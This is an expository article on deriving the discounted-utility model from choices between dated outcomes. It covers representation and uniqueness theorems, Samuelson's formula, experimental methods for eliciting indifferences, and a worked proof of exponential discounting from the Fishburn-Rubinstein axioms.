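# Deriving discounted utility from choices between dated outcomes

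## Dated outcomes, preferences and the discounted-utility formula

Discounted utility is the standard economic model of how people choose between outcomes they would receive at different times. Under the model, an offer such as $100 in a year has a utility, which depends only on the amount, and a discount weight, which depends only on the wait. The offer's value is the product of the two, and a person who fits the model takes whichever offer has the higher value. Economists cannot observe utilities or weights directly, only choices, such as whether someone takes $81 now, takes $100 in a year, or does not mind which. Deriving discounted utility means using such choices to find out when suitable utility and weight functions exist, how to calculate them, and how much about them the choices leave open.

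### Dated outcomes and streams

A dated outcome, written (x, t), is an outcome x together with the delay t before it arrives. With delays in years, $81 now is (81, 0) and $100 in a year is (100, 1). In their survey *Choice Over Time*, Manzini and Mariotti (2007) treat (x, t) as a risk-free promise, so a person who turns down (100, 1) does not do so for fear that the payer will default. They let x be zero or a gain, with zero standing for the status quo. They also take the person to judge every promise from today. The notation does not specify whether she would still rank two payments the same way once the earlier one fell due.

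A dated outcome is a single payment on a given date, with nothing else received. Salaries, loans and pensions have many payments, so economists represent them as streams, which list one outcome for each period. For example, (100, 0, 50) is $100 now, nothing next year and $50 the year after. (Tjalling Koopmans, whose work on streams dates from 1960, called them programs.) A dated outcome is a stream with zeros in every other period, so $100 in a year becomes (0, 100, 0). *One-Switch Discount Functions* (2017) instead uses finite sequences of dated outcomes, in which each payment carries its own date. This is convenient when payments come at irregular intervals.

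### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A ≽ B means that the person finds option A at least as good as option B. If she also finds B at least as good as A, she is indifferent, written A ~ B. Otherwise, she strictly prefers A. In almost all the theory, this relation is assumed to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, she finds one at least as good as the other. She may be indifferent between $40 now and $500 in thirty years, for example, but she must have some view of how they compare. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

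A representation is a rule V that gives every option a number, such that V(A) is at least V(B) exactly when A ≽ B. No such rule exists if preferences aren't transitive. Suppose someone prefers $100 in a year to $81 now, $81 now to $90 in six months, and $90 in six months to $100 in a year. Then the number for $100 in a year would have to be larger than itself.

Economists call such numbers utilities. Manzini and Mariotti follow the usual practice in economics, where preferences come first and utility only describes them in numerical form. It does not measure the pleasure that the money will bring, which is closer to what psychologists often mean by the term.

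### Three formulas

If a complete and transitive preference is also continuous (small changes in amount or date do not make the ranking jump) and favours larger amounts and earlier dates, then it can be represented by a function V(x, t) that rises with the amount x and falls with the delay t. These conditions are mild, and V may still need a separate value for every combination of amount and delay. Discounted-utility formulas impose more structure on V.

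The discounted-utility formula is V(x, t) = D(t)u(x), where V(x, t) is the value of receiving outcome x after delay t, u is the utility function, D is the discount function, and D(0) = 1. This formula assumes that amount and delay act separately, so a given delay removes the same fraction of utility from every outcome. If D(1) = 0.9, a year's delay removes a tenth of the utility of $10 and of $10,000. The fraction applies to utility, not to money. Suppose a person is indifferent between $81 now and $100 in a year, and u(x) is the square root of x. The formula fits her indifference because u(81) = 9 and 0.9 × u(100) = 9, although she would accept 19 per cent less money to avoid the wait.

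**δ^t u(x)** is the special case in which D(t) = δ^t for a constant discount factor δ between 0 and 1, called exponential discounting. It further assumes that each additional year removes the same fraction of the remaining weight. With δ = 0.9 the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729. The more general D(t) also allows weights such as 1, 0.7, 0.63, where the first year of waiting removes 30 per cent of utility and the second removes only 10 per cent of what remains.

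The value of a stream that gives x₀ now, x₁ after one period, and so on is D(0)u(x₀) + D(1)u(x₁) + D(2)u(x₂) + …. A person's ranking of single payments, however regular, does not determine how she ranks combinations of them. Adding the terms assumes that each outcome's contribution does not depend on what arrives in other periods. If u(0) = 0, empty periods contribute nothing, so the value of a single payment x at time t is D(t)u(x). Replacing D(t) with δ^t gives the version that most economists mean by the discounted-utility model, and some authors use the name "discounted utility" only for that version.

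The conditions on preferences that lie behind these formulas have names of their own:

- *Impatience*: the person prefers to receive a good outcome sooner.
- *Stationarity*: adding the same delay to both options leaves their ranking unchanged, so that someone indifferent between $81 now and $100 in one year is also indifferent between $81 in ten years and $100 in eleven.
- *Independence across periods*: the ranking of two streams does not depend on the outcomes they have in common. In an example from Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a diner's choice between Italian and Thai food tonight should not depend on whether she ate Italian last night.

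### What a representation theorem does

The claim that someone maximises discounted utility is about functions that nobody can observe, so it is hard to know what would count against it. A representation theorem translates the claim into conditions on preferences. It proves that whenever these conditions hold, there are functions u and D for which the formula ranks options exactly as the person does. Many such theorems also prove the converse, that the conditions hold whenever the formula represents the person's preferences. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) presents its theorem as an equivalence of this kind for exponentially discounted streams.

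The backward direction makes the formula testable. Suppose the person who is indifferent between $81 now and $100 in a year prefers $100 in eleven years to $81 in ten. If δ^t u(x) represented her preferences, the indifference would give u(81) = δu(100). Multiplying both sides by δ^10 gives δ^10 u(81) = δ^11 u(100), so she would also be indifferent between the two distant payments, which contradicts her preference. No utility function and discount factor can therefore fit her, and her answers to two questions are enough to show this without estimating either.

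The translation is useful only if the conditions refer to preferences alone. Bleichrodt and colleagues make this point in criticizing DeGroot's 1970 derivation of expected utility, the theory that values a gamble by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. DeGroot used expected utility itself to define which options the axioms covered. They observe that if this is allowed, the theorem becomes a tautology, since one could just as easily adopt the formula as an axiom.

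A theorem of this kind addresses the uniqueness of a representation as well as its existence. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, list representation and uniqueness as the two fundamental problems of measurement. The uniqueness problem is to determine how many different sets of numbers would have served equally well. For example, one can measure length by laying rods end to end and giving them numbers that add up accordingly. Narens and Luce (1986) explain that any two additive measures of this type differ only by a positive factor, so the measure is unique once someone has chosen a unit. The ratio of two rods' lengths is therefore a fact about the rods, while the number assigned to each rod also depends on the unit. Likewise, the uniqueness clause in a theorem about discounting shows which features of u and D reflect the person's preferences and which depend on the economist's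 choice of scale.

### Three degrees of uniqueness

On its own, V(x, t) represents only a ranking of dated outcomes, so it can be replaced by any transformation that keeps larger numbers larger and ties tied. Suppose someone prefers $100 now to both $81 now and $100 in a year, and is indifferent between the last two. The numbers 10, 9, 9 represent this ranking, as do 100, 81, 81 and 3, 2, 2. The gap between the best option and the others is 1, 19 and 1 respectively, so its size has no meaning.

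*Uniqueness up to scale.* Suppose the representation has the form δ^t u(x), with δ fixed at 0.9 and u(x) equal to the square root of x. Indifference between $81 now and $100 in a year then means that 9 = 0.9 × 10. Doubling u preserves the indifference, since 18 = 0.9 × 20. Adding 1 to u does not, because $81 now would be worth 10 and $100 in a year would be worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. Adding 1 would also make receiving nothing today worth 1 and receiving nothing next year worth 0.9, although the date of a non-payment should not matter. For a given δ, u is therefore unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. Manzini and Mariotti report this result from Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 theorem on single dated outcomes. The condition that δ is given matters because choices between single dated outcomes do not determine δ.

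*Uniqueness up to scale and level.* For streams, the set of allowable changes to u is different again. With δ = 0.9 and square-root utility as before, compare the stream (100, 0), which pays $100 now and nothing next year, with the stream (49, 16). Their values are 10 + 0 = 10 and 7 + 0.9 × 4 = 10.6, so the person prefers (49, 16). Adding 1 to u raises both values by 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, to 11.9 and 12.5, which leaves the ranking unchanged. With infinitely many periods, the addition is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, again the same for every stream. Doubling u also preserves the ranking. Squaring u, however, gives 100 for (100, 0) and 49 + 0.9 × 16 = 63.4 for (49, 16), which reverses the preference. Utility is now like temperature, whose zero and degree size are conventions but whose differences can be meaningfully compared. The step from $0 to $16 adds more utility than the step from $49 to $100 (4 against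 3), and such comparisons explain why the person gives up $51 today for $16 next year. Economists call such a utility function cardinal. In the theorem of Bleichrodt and colleagues, the unit and level of utility can be chosen freely, while the discount factor is unique.

Adding a constant to u leaves the ranking of streams unchanged only if every stream has the same number of periods. *One-Switch Discount Functions* allows sequences with any finite number of payments, so adding 1 to u would favor a sequence merely for being longer. The paper therefore requires u(0) = 0.

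### Samuelson's assumption

Paul Samuelson proposed the formula in "A Note on Measurement of Utility" (1937), before the theorems that derive it from preferences. He was mainly interested in measuring utility. What people buy at various prices and incomes shows how they rank baskets of goods, but infinitely many utility functions agree with any such ranking. Samuelson wanted to use choices over time to single out one of these functions, up to scale and origin.

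In Samuelson's procedure, a person receives a sum of money and decides how to spread her spending over a period, while whatever remains unspent earns interest at a rate r. He assumed that she maximises the total, over the period, of U(x)e^(−πt), where x is her rate of spending at time t and π is a constant discount rate. (The weight e^(−πt) is δ^t with δ = e^(−π), so a π of about 0.105 corresponds to δ = 0.9.) At the best plan she cannot gain by moving a dollar from one date to another, so her marginal utility, the extra utility of a little more spending, changes over time at the rate π − r. If r is five percentage points above π, and she plans to spend $100 a day now and $110 a day in a year, then marginal utility at $110 must be about 95 per cent of marginal utility at $100. Following the plan from date to date gives her marginal utility curve over the whole range of spending. To find π,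 one would vary the interest rate until she planned to spend evenly, at which point r and π are equal.

All of this assumes the discounted sum. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that the theory of choice over time was a side effect of Samuelson's attempt to measure utility, whereas Frederick and colleagues say he also set out to model intertemporal choice over many periods. The passages Fievet quotes from the opening of Samuelson's note are about measuring the marginal utility of income, which supports her reading.

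Samuelson had little confidence in the premise. He took the discount rate to be constant "for simplicity", called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise an integral of this form, and denied any connection between his utility and welfare. Fifteen years later he remarked that the wine he drank yesterday could be expected to affect his trade-off today between wine and milk, an objection to independence across periods. Economists adopted the formula anyway, which Frederick and colleagues attribute to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest. By the early 1980s, according to *Measuring Time Preferences* by Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, almost all economists used it.

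By then theorists were asking which preferences would justify the formula. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) showed that a set of postulates about the ranking of infinite streams implies impatience for broad classes of streams. Fishburn and Rubinstein studied the simpler case of a single payment at a single date, starting from indifferences like the one between $81 now and $100 in a year.

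## Eliciting indifferences between dated outcomes

A single choice cannot establish an indifference such as (81, 0) ~ (100, 1). If a person takes $81 now over $100 in a year, she finds the $81 at least as good, but she may strictly prefer it, or be indifferent and have picked at random. Experimenters therefore use two choices to bound the amount that makes her indifferent. Suppose she takes $82 now over $100 in a year, but waits for the $100 when offered $80 now. If she prefers more money to less and her preferences are continuous, some amount from $80 to $82 now is exactly as good to her as $100 in a year. That amount is the present equivalent of (100, 1).

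### Lists, stated amounts and stepwise narrowing

A choice list, or multiple price list, puts many such choices on one page. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, used lists in which a delayed payment stays the same in every row while the earlier payment falls by $2 a row, down to $2. If the delayed payment is $40 in twelve months, one participant's answers might look like this:

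| Row | Today | In 12 months | Her choice | Present equivalent of the $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $40 | today | at most $40 |
| 2 | $38 | $40 | today | at most $38 |
| 3 | $36 | $40 | today | at most $36 |
| 4 | $34 | $40 | today | at most $34 |
| 5 | $32 | $40 | today | at most $32 |
| 6 | $30 | $40 | wait | at least $30 |
| 7 | $28 | $40 | wait | at least $28 |
| 8–20 | $26 down to $2 | $40 | wait | at least $26 |

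Her answers in rows 5 and 6 show that her present equivalent lies between $30 and $32, and the other answers follow from these two if she prefers more money to less. Enke and colleagues take the midpoint, here $31, or 77.5 per cent of the later amount. If utility is proportional to money, D(1) is between 0.75 and 0.80. If utility is the square root of the amount, D(1) is between about 0.87 and 0.89. The list measures only an amount of money, so converting it into a discount weight requires a utility function from another source.

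Experimenters who want careful answers usually pay out the participant's choice in one randomly selected row. In theory, this can distort the answers of people who violate the independence axiom of expected utility, but Cohen and colleagues conclude from several tests that the distortion is unlikely to be large. They also found little systematic difference between answers given for real and hypothetical payments, although several comparisons had only 20 to 40 participants and one had six.

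In matching, the participant states the amount herself, so every question yields an exact indifference instead of an interval, but she needs a reason to state it truthfully. A procedure by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964) provides one by drawing a random amount after she answers. If the draw exceeds her stated present equivalent, she receives the draw now, and otherwise she receives $100 in a year. Suppose her true figure is $81. If she states $90 and the draw is $85, she gets the delayed payment, worth $81 to her, instead of $85 now. If she states $70 and the draw is $75, she gets $75 instead of the delayed payment. Misstating can only leave her worse off, so she has a reason to answer truthfully if she understands the rules.

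In stepwise narrowing, or titration, the experimenter asks one question at a time and uses each answer to choose the next. She might offer a participant $50 now or $100 in a year, then raise the immediate amount to $75 if he chooses to wait, and to $87.50 if he waits again. Each answer halves the interval, so six answers narrow a range of $100 to about $1.56. Cohen and colleagues point out that a participant can exploit the adjustment. If the later amount rises whenever he refuses to wait, he can feign impatience in the early rounds to get a larger delayed payment. To remove this incentive, the experimenter can fix the full list of possible questions in advance, draw the one to be paid from it, and infer his answer from the interval his choices revealed.

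The indifferences a study measures depend partly on which of these methods it uses. According to Cohen and colleagues, Freeman and co-authors found that participants demanded a higher return for waiting on choice lists than in two versions of matching, which gave similar results to each other. Read and Roelofsma also found lower required returns in matching than in single choices shown in random order. Hardisty and co-authors argued that offering ready-made options is more likely to anchor people's answers but better predicts their behaviour outside the laboratory.

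Choices between money sooner and money later nevertheless dominate the field. Cohen and colleagues searched Google Scholar in 2014 and found 222 papers reporting measurements of time preferences, more than 60 per cent of which used such choices. That share covers every format. According to the review, most published studies of this kind use choice lists, matching or randomly ordered single choices.

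### Varying the earlier amount, the later amount or the delay

The list above varies the earlier amount, which has two advantages. First, the range has natural limits. If a person is impatient and likes money, her present equivalent of a later $40 lies between $0 and $40. Second, present equivalents put all dated outcomes on one scale. If she values $100 in a year at $81 now and $120 in two years at $85 now, she should prefer the second payment. Present equivalents therefore represent her ranking even if amount and delay do not act separately.

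Many studies instead fix the earlier amount and raise the later one, for instance offering $10 today against $11, $12 or $13 tomorrow. This makes the reward for waiting easy to see. But the later amount has no upper limit, so someone who would need $25 to wait never switches on a list that stops at $20.

The third possibility is to fix both amounts and vary the wait. A person's delay equivalent is the delay at which, say, $100 is as good as $81 now. Suppose it is 12 months, and that she is also indifferent between $81 in 12 months and $100 in 30 months. With delays in months, the discounted-utility formula gives D(12)u(100) = u(81) and D(30)u(100) = D(12)u(81). Dividing the second equation by the first eliminates u and gives D(30) = D(12)². Exponential discounting would have put the second indifference at 24 months, so she becomes more patient as both payments move further into the future,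 whatever her utility function. Cohen and colleagues describe a list of this kind by Ericson and Noor that can identify the shape of the discount function but not its level. A practical drawback is that delay equivalents can be very long. Enke and colleagues asked about delays of up to seven years, but only with hypothetical money, and stopped at one year when they paid in vouchers.

### Several switches, no switch and coarse steps

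Some participants switch more than once. If someone takes $32 today, waits when the offer is $30 and then takes $28, no present equivalent fits her answers. She may have misread a row, or she may have no precise valuation to report. Software can allow only one switch, as in the lists of Enke and colleagues, but this does not make the underlying valuation more precise. Repeating a list can reveal the imprecision. In one treatment run by Enke and colleagues, each participant completed two randomly selected lists twice, and the answers differed in 60 per cent of the repetitions.

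Some participants never switch. A participant who takes today's money in every row of the $40 list shows only that her present equivalent is below $2. One who always waits, even when both options pay $40, either prefers to be paid later or is inattentive. On a list that varies the later amount, coding someone who never waits as switching in the last row understates her impatience. Dropping her removes one of the most impatient people from the sample. It is better to extend the list or treat her answer as a bound on her indifference point.

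In matching, rounding is visible when answers cluster at multiples of $5 or $10. In a list, the experimenter does the rounding by choosing the steps, and this distorts estimates most at short delays. Suppose someone who is perfectly patient over a week takes the money today in the top row, where both amounts are $40, and waits once today's amount falls to $38. The midpoint rule assigns her a present equivalent of $39, a loss of 2.5 per cent. Annualised with the formula that Enke and colleagues use, this becomes a discount rate of about 70 per cent. Over a year, the same rounding would give a rate of 2.5 per cent. Coarse steps can therefore make people look extremely impatient over short delays, so lists for those delays need finer steps.

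### Distrust, inconvenience and interest rates

A delayed payment can also seem less certain to arrive than an immediate one. Suppose a participant does not discount at all, and values money in proportion to its amount, but believes there is one chance in ten that the experimenter will never send a delayed payment. She values $40 at $36 whether it is due in a month or in a year. Her answers fit a discount function that falls from 1 to 0.9 with any delay and then stays flat, as though she had a special taste for immediate money.

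A fixed cost, by contrast, makes her appear to discount small amounts more steeply than large ones. If she trusts the experimenter but collecting a later payment involves $2 worth of trouble, she values $40 later at $38 and $400 later at $398, so she appears to discount the small amount by 5 per cent and the large one by half a per cent. Cohen and colleagues call steeper discounting of small amounts one of the most robust findings in the literature, but an experimenter who has not equalised collection costs cannot tell how much of it those costs explain.

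The direct remedy is to make every payment equally reliable and equally easy to collect. Enke and colleagues did this by paying some participants in food-delivery vouchers. They credited each voucher to the participant's account within ten hours of the study, so participants could see even the vouchers they could not yet spend. Each voucher was valid for seven days from its date, and participants got reminders a day before it became valid and a day before it expired.

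Another remedy is to delay both options a little, for example by offering $81 in a week against $100 in a year and a week. Any distrust or inconvenience that comes with being paid later then affects both. But this also removes the immediate payment, which may be what the experimenter wants to study. With the weights 1, 0.7, 0.63 from the previous section, choices between payments in one and two years reveal only the ratio 0.63/0.7 = 0.9, not the 30 per cent drop in the first year. To detect that drop, the experimenter must include some lists with an immediate option and make the immediate payment no more trustworthy or convenient than the others, though even the vouchers for "today" could take ten hours to arrive.

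Equal payment methods do not solve the problem that people can borrow and save. If a participant can do both at 5 per cent, $100 in a year is worth $95.24 now whatever her tastes. If she wants to spend at once, she can borrow $95.24 and repay it with the $100. She should therefore wait if the offer today is below $95.24 and take today's offer if it is above. The discounted-utility formula fits her answers perfectly, with u(x) = x and δ = 1/1.05, but this δ comes from the bank's interest rate rather than her tastes.

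In practice, borrowing costs more than saving earns. Suppose someone choosing between money today and $100 in a year can borrow at 20 per cent and save at 2 per cent. She should refuse any offer today below $83.33 and accept any above $98.04, so her tastes can matter only between these limits. Cohen and colleagues trace this approach to Coller and Williams (1999), who treated answers at the limits as censored data. Cubitt and Read (2007) objected that answers between the limits do not reveal the discount rate either. Someone who would rather consume an extra $20 next period than an extra $15 now may still take the $15, because she can spread it over both periods.

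Researchers disagree about whether participants reason like this. Krupka and Stephens studied 1,194 people between 1972 and 1974 and found that the return they required for waiting fell when their household finances improved, and that it rose by 35 percentage points over the period. They attributed this rise to inflation and financial constraints, not changing tastes. In another study, more than half of the participants who took an immediate cheque over a larger one two weeks later then waited more than two weeks to cash it. However, Andersen and co-authors found that their Danish data fitted best if people spent each payment on receipt, though they assumed the same about lottery winnings when estimating utility. Nearly 90 per cent of the papers in the 2014 search made no allowance for moving consumption between dates. Experimenters can reduce the problem by offering rewards that are hard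 to store or trade, such as food to eat on the spot or unpleasant work. For money, the indifferences are best read as a ranking of payments, which is all the theorems on dated outcomes require.

### Mistakes in valuing delayed payments

Even a participant with stable tastes, full trust and no bank account may be unable to work out what a delayed payment is worth to her. Enke and colleagues tested how far this difficulty explains a common pattern in list data, in which people discount at a much higher annual rate over short delays than over long ones. They gave 500 participants ordinary lists and "mirrors" of the same lists with no delay. In a mirror, the participant values a payment such as "$40 shrunk 12 times", each time by 4 per cent, and receives the result immediately. The correct value is $40 × 0.96¹² = $24.51, and any other valuation can only cost her money.

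The participants undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. As a result, their apparent annual impatience fell by 4.8 percentage points for each additional twelve steps, compared with 5.6 points for each additional year in the ordinary lists. People who valued a mirror highly also tended to value the matching delayed payment highly (correlation 0.34). In two further treatments, participants reported how sure they were of their valuations. In decisions with no reported doubt and no inconsistency between repeated lists, the decline in impatience was only a tenth as strong as in the others. The pattern became stronger in a final treatment, in which 302 participants saw amounts or delays written as algebraic expressions and had a time limit of 25 seconds.

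The ends of the list may account for part of the mirror result. A payment of $40 shrunk 84 times is worth $1.30, less than the $2 in the bottom row, so any wrong answer is too high. After one step it is worth $38.40, and almost any wrong answer is too low. Random errors would therefore push answers in the observed direction, whether they came from hard arithmetic or from carelessness. The result still supports the conclusion that errors can imitate declining impatience, but it is less certain that the errors come from the difficulty of discounting.

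Enke and colleagues also tried the remedy of delaying both payments. Moving them several months into the future lowered annual impatience in the ordinary lists by about 4 percentage points. The corresponding change in the mirrors raised it by almost as much, so valuation errors cannot explain the fall. The researchers recommend comparing choices with and without the delay to measure a taste for immediacy, because the interval between the payments stays the same and errors in judging its length largely cancel.

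In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) question two of the methods behind these conclusions: treating low confidence as a sign of error, and inferring errors in one task from similar behaviour in another. In lottery experiments with more than 4,000 participants, they found that people often report low confidence for other reasons, such as not knowing how a gamble will turn out. They also found that riskless tasks produced the same patterns as risky ones largely because some participants thought the riskless tasks involved risk. When participants understood the tasks, most of the resemblance disappeared.

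In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) concede that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about whether low confidence implies a mistake. They stand by their conclusion about discounting because several independent tests support it. In a follow-up survey of 206 people, in 74 per cent of the cases where participants had blamed their low confidence mainly on not knowing what they would receive, they said that this had made the decision itself hard, not that they had misread the question.

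The criticism applies only partly to delay. Some participants may have treated a shrinking payment as a delayed one, especially if they had just completed the ordinary lists, and this could have inflated the correlation of 0.34. It matters less for the comparison of average patterns, because Enke and colleagues used only each participant's first task there. Neither the inconsistent answers to repeated lists nor the effect of the algebraic descriptions depends on either of the disputed methods.

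## Constructing exponential discounting from single dated outcomes

Once an experimenter has measured a person's indifferences and accepted them as accurate, the next task is to find a utility function u and a discount factor δ that reproduce them, if any exist. *Time Preference* (Fishburn and Rubinstein, 1982) gives five axioms about single dated outcomes that guarantee that a formula of the form δ^t u(x) represents the person's preferences. One can prove the theorem by constructing u directly from indifferences, so the proof also gives a method for calculating it.

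Kelvin Lancaster worked on the problem before Fishburn and Rubinstein. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) credits the dated-outcome model to his 1963 work as well as to theirs, and HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists him among the economists who tried to derive impatience from more basic axioms. Fishburn and Rubinstein instead took impatience as an axiom and derived the constant discount factor.

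Single dated outcomes are a narrow subject, but some problems have this form. When two people bargain over a dollar, for example, the result is one division agreed on one date. Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model used preferences over such outcomes, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, list the conditions he imposed on those preferences.

### The five axioms

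The axioms below follow Manzini and Mariotti's version, in which outcomes are non-negative amounts of money. The symbol ≻ means strict preference.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | ≽ is complete and transitive | She can compare any two dated outcomes, and her comparisons fit together |
| Monotonicity | If x > y, then (x, t) ≻ (y, t) | On any one date, more money is better |
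| Continuity | For every (y, s), the set of (x, t) with (x, t) ≽ (y, s) is closed, and so is the set with (y, s) ≽ (x, t) | Small changes in amount or delay do not make the ranking jump |
| Impatience | If s < t, then (x, s) ≻ (x, t) for x > 0, and (0, s) ~ (0, t) | Sooner is better, but the date of receiving nothing does not matter |
| Stationarity | If (x, t) ~ (y, t + d), then (x, s) ~ (y, s + d) | If a wait of d makes up for the difference between two amounts at one date, it does so at every date |

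**Weak order** excludes people who have no view about some comparisons and people whose preferences form a cycle. *A General Theory of Time Preferences* (Ok and Masatlioglu, 2003) describes someone who prefers $100 today to $250 in two weeks, $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, and $200 next week to $100 today. Ok and Masatlioglu do not find this very odd. An extra $50 is enough to make her wait one more week, but an extra $150 is not enough to make her wait two weeks.

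**Monotonicity** excludes someone who treats $100 and $101 on the same day as equally good because the difference is too small to matter to her.

**Continuity** excludes a person who would take any positive sum today, however small, over $100 tomorrow. She would still prefer the $100 to getting nothing today, so her ranking jumps at zero. If delays can take any value, continuity also excludes the distrustful participant who values $40 at $36 as soon as there is any delay. But if payments can arrive only at yearly intervals, continuity allows a sudden drop in value between today and next year, because there are no shorter delays over which the value should have fallen gradually.

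**Impatience** excludes anyone who would rather receive money later, perhaps because she expects to waste it if she gets it now. It excludes the distrustful participant a second time, because she likes $40 in a year as much as $40 in a month.

The clause about zero rules out preferences in which each year of delay costs a fixed amount. Suppose each year of waiting costs a person $19, so that x after t years is worth x − 19t today. She is indifferent between $81 now and $100 in a year, and between $62 now and $100 in two years. Her preferences are stationary, because an extra year takes $19 from both options. They also fit the exponential formula with δ = 0.9 and u(x) = 0.9^((100 − x)/19). But this function gives u(0) ≈ 0.57, so $0 today is worth more than $0 next year, contrary to the axiom.

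In bargaining, the two kinds of preference lead to very different results. Binmore and colleagues consider two players who take turns proposing how to divide a dollar. If both have utility proportional to money and a discount factor of 0.9 per round, the player who proposes first gets 1/1.9, or about 53 cents. If instead each round costs each player a fixed sum, and the first player's cost is even slightly lower than the other's, the first player gets the whole dollar.

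**Stationarity** rules out a willingness to wait that depends on how far away both payments are. The table states it only for indifferences, but with the other axioms it also covers strict preferences. Ok and Masatlioglu report that most people seem to prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in a year and a day to $100 in a year. Manzini and Mariotti show why no one who satisfies the axioms can choose this way. By continuity, some amount below $100, say $97, is as good now as $110 tomorrow. By stationarity, $97 in a year is as good as $110 in a year and a day. By monotonicity, $100 in a year is better than $97 in a year, so by transitivity it is also better than $110 in a year and a day. The reversal therefore shows that at least one of weak order, monotonicity, continuity and stationarity fails, although economists usually blame stationarity.

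### The case for stationarity

Stationarity can be derived from two simpler principles, time invariance and time consistency. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2023) takes this argument from Yoram Halevy (2015) and extends it to random delays. Time invariance means that a person's preferences over delayed payments do not depend on when she chooses. Time consistency means that her ranking of payments on fixed calendar dates does not change as the dates approach. Suppose she is indifferent today between $81 now and $100 in a year. By time invariance, in ten years she will be indifferent between $81 then and $100 a year later. By time consistency, she ranks those two payments the same way today, so she is indifferent now between $81 in ten years and $100 in eleven.

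The argument depends on premises that people may violate. Someone who expects to be more patient once her children have left home violates time invariance, even if she never changes her mind about a plan. Time consistency is an attractive standard for planning, but people's choices do not necessarily meet it. Fishburn and Rubinstein wrote of their own axiom that "we know of no persuasive argument for stationarity as a psychologically viable assumption", and went on to look for representations that do without it.

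Without stationarity, their axioms give only the general function V(x, t). Adding stationarity gives the exponential theorem, which states that for any δ between 0 and 1, there is a continuous increasing function u with u(0) = 0 such that (x, t) ≽ (y, s) exactly when δ^t u(x) ≥ δ^s u(y). Replacing stationarity with the weaker Thomsen condition gives D(t)u(x), the starting point of Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko's *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016).

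### Building utility from delay equivalents

Let delays take any value, and let amounts run from zero to $100. For each positive amount x, let γ(x) be its delay equivalent, the wait that makes $100 as good as x now:

(x, 0) ~ (100, γ(x)).

The delay equivalent of $100 itself is zero, and smaller amounts have longer ones.

The axioms do not directly assume that γ(x) exists, but they imply it. Suppose a person preferred $100 at any delay, even a thousand years, to $5 now. Let p(t) be the present equivalent of $100 after t years. It falls as t grows but never goes below $5, so it approaches a limit p of at least $5 without reaching it. By stationarity, p(t) delayed by a year is as good as $100 after t + 1 years, which is as good as p(t + 1) now and therefore better than p now. Taking the limit, continuity implies that p in a year is at least as good as p now. But p is positive, so this contradicts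 impatience. At some delay, then, $100 is worse than $5 now. Because the value of the $100 falls continuously with delay, the two are equally good at some delay, and impatience implies that there is only one.

Now pick any δ between 0 and 1 and define

u(x) = δ^γ(x), with u(0) = 0.

To check that δ^t u(x) ranks every pair correctly, take two dated outcomes (x, t) and (y, s) with positive amounts.

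1. By the definition of γ, (x, 0) ~ (100, γ(x)). Stationarity allows a delay of t on both sides, so (x, t) ~ (100, t + γ(x)).
2. In the same way, (y, s) ~ (100, s + γ(y)).
3. By transitivity, she ranks (x, t) and (y, s) as she ranks $100 after t + γ(x) years and $100 after s + γ(y) years.
4. By impatience, the shorter wait for $100 is better. So (x, t) ≽ (y, s) exactly when t + γ(x) ≤ s + γ(y).
5. Raising δ to a smaller power gives a larger number, because δ is below 1. So the condition in step 4 holds exactly when δ^(t + γ(x)) ≥ δ^(s + γ(y)), which is the same as δ^t u(x) ≥ δ^s u(y).

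If one of the amounts is zero, its value in the formula is zero, and the person ranks it below every positive amount at every date. This completes the proof.

All the economic content is in step 4, where stationarity converts every payment into a wait for $100 and the person prefers the shortest wait. Exponents enter only in step 5, to turn a sum of waits into the familiar product, and any δ below 1 works equally well. Manzini and Mariotti make the same point by taking logarithms. For positive amounts, this replaces the discounted formula with one that subtracts the delay from a utility for the amount.

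Take a person with these three indifferences:

| Amount now | Delay at which $100 is as good | u(x) with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | 1 |
| $90 | half a year | 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.949 |
| $81 | one year | 0.9 |
| $65.61 | two years | 0.81 |

The numbers are the square roots of the amounts divided by 10, so this is the square-root utility of the earlier examples on a different scale. Adding the waits shows that $90 in two years is as good as $100 in 2.5 years, and $81 in one year is as good as $100 in two years, so she takes the $81. The formula gives the same choice, since 0.81 × 0.949 ≈ 0.77 is less than 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

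The table also predicts indifferences that the experimenter has not measured. $90 in half a year should be as good as $81 now, and $81 in a year should be as good as $65.61 now, because both are as good as $100 in two years. If the person says instead that $70 now is as good as $81 in a year, her answers violate the axioms, because they make $70 now and $65.61 now equally good. No choice of δ and u would fit those answers. Questions like these test the theory better than the three original answers, which fit the formula whatever delays she names, provided that smaller amounts have longer delays.

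Monotonicity bounds the utility of amounts the experimenter has not asked about, so the utility of $85 must lie between 0.9 and 0.949. In practice, measured delay equivalents are also only intervals. If γ(81) is known only to be between 11 and 13 months, u(81) lies between about 0.892 and 0.908.

For an amount above $100, the comparison is between $100 now and the larger amount later. If $100 now is as good as $120 in a year, then 0.9 × u(120) = u(100) = 1, so u(120) = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. Given δ, each indifference fixes the ratio of u(x) to u(100), so the only free choice left is the value of u(100), which sets the scale.

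### Dates that come in whole periods

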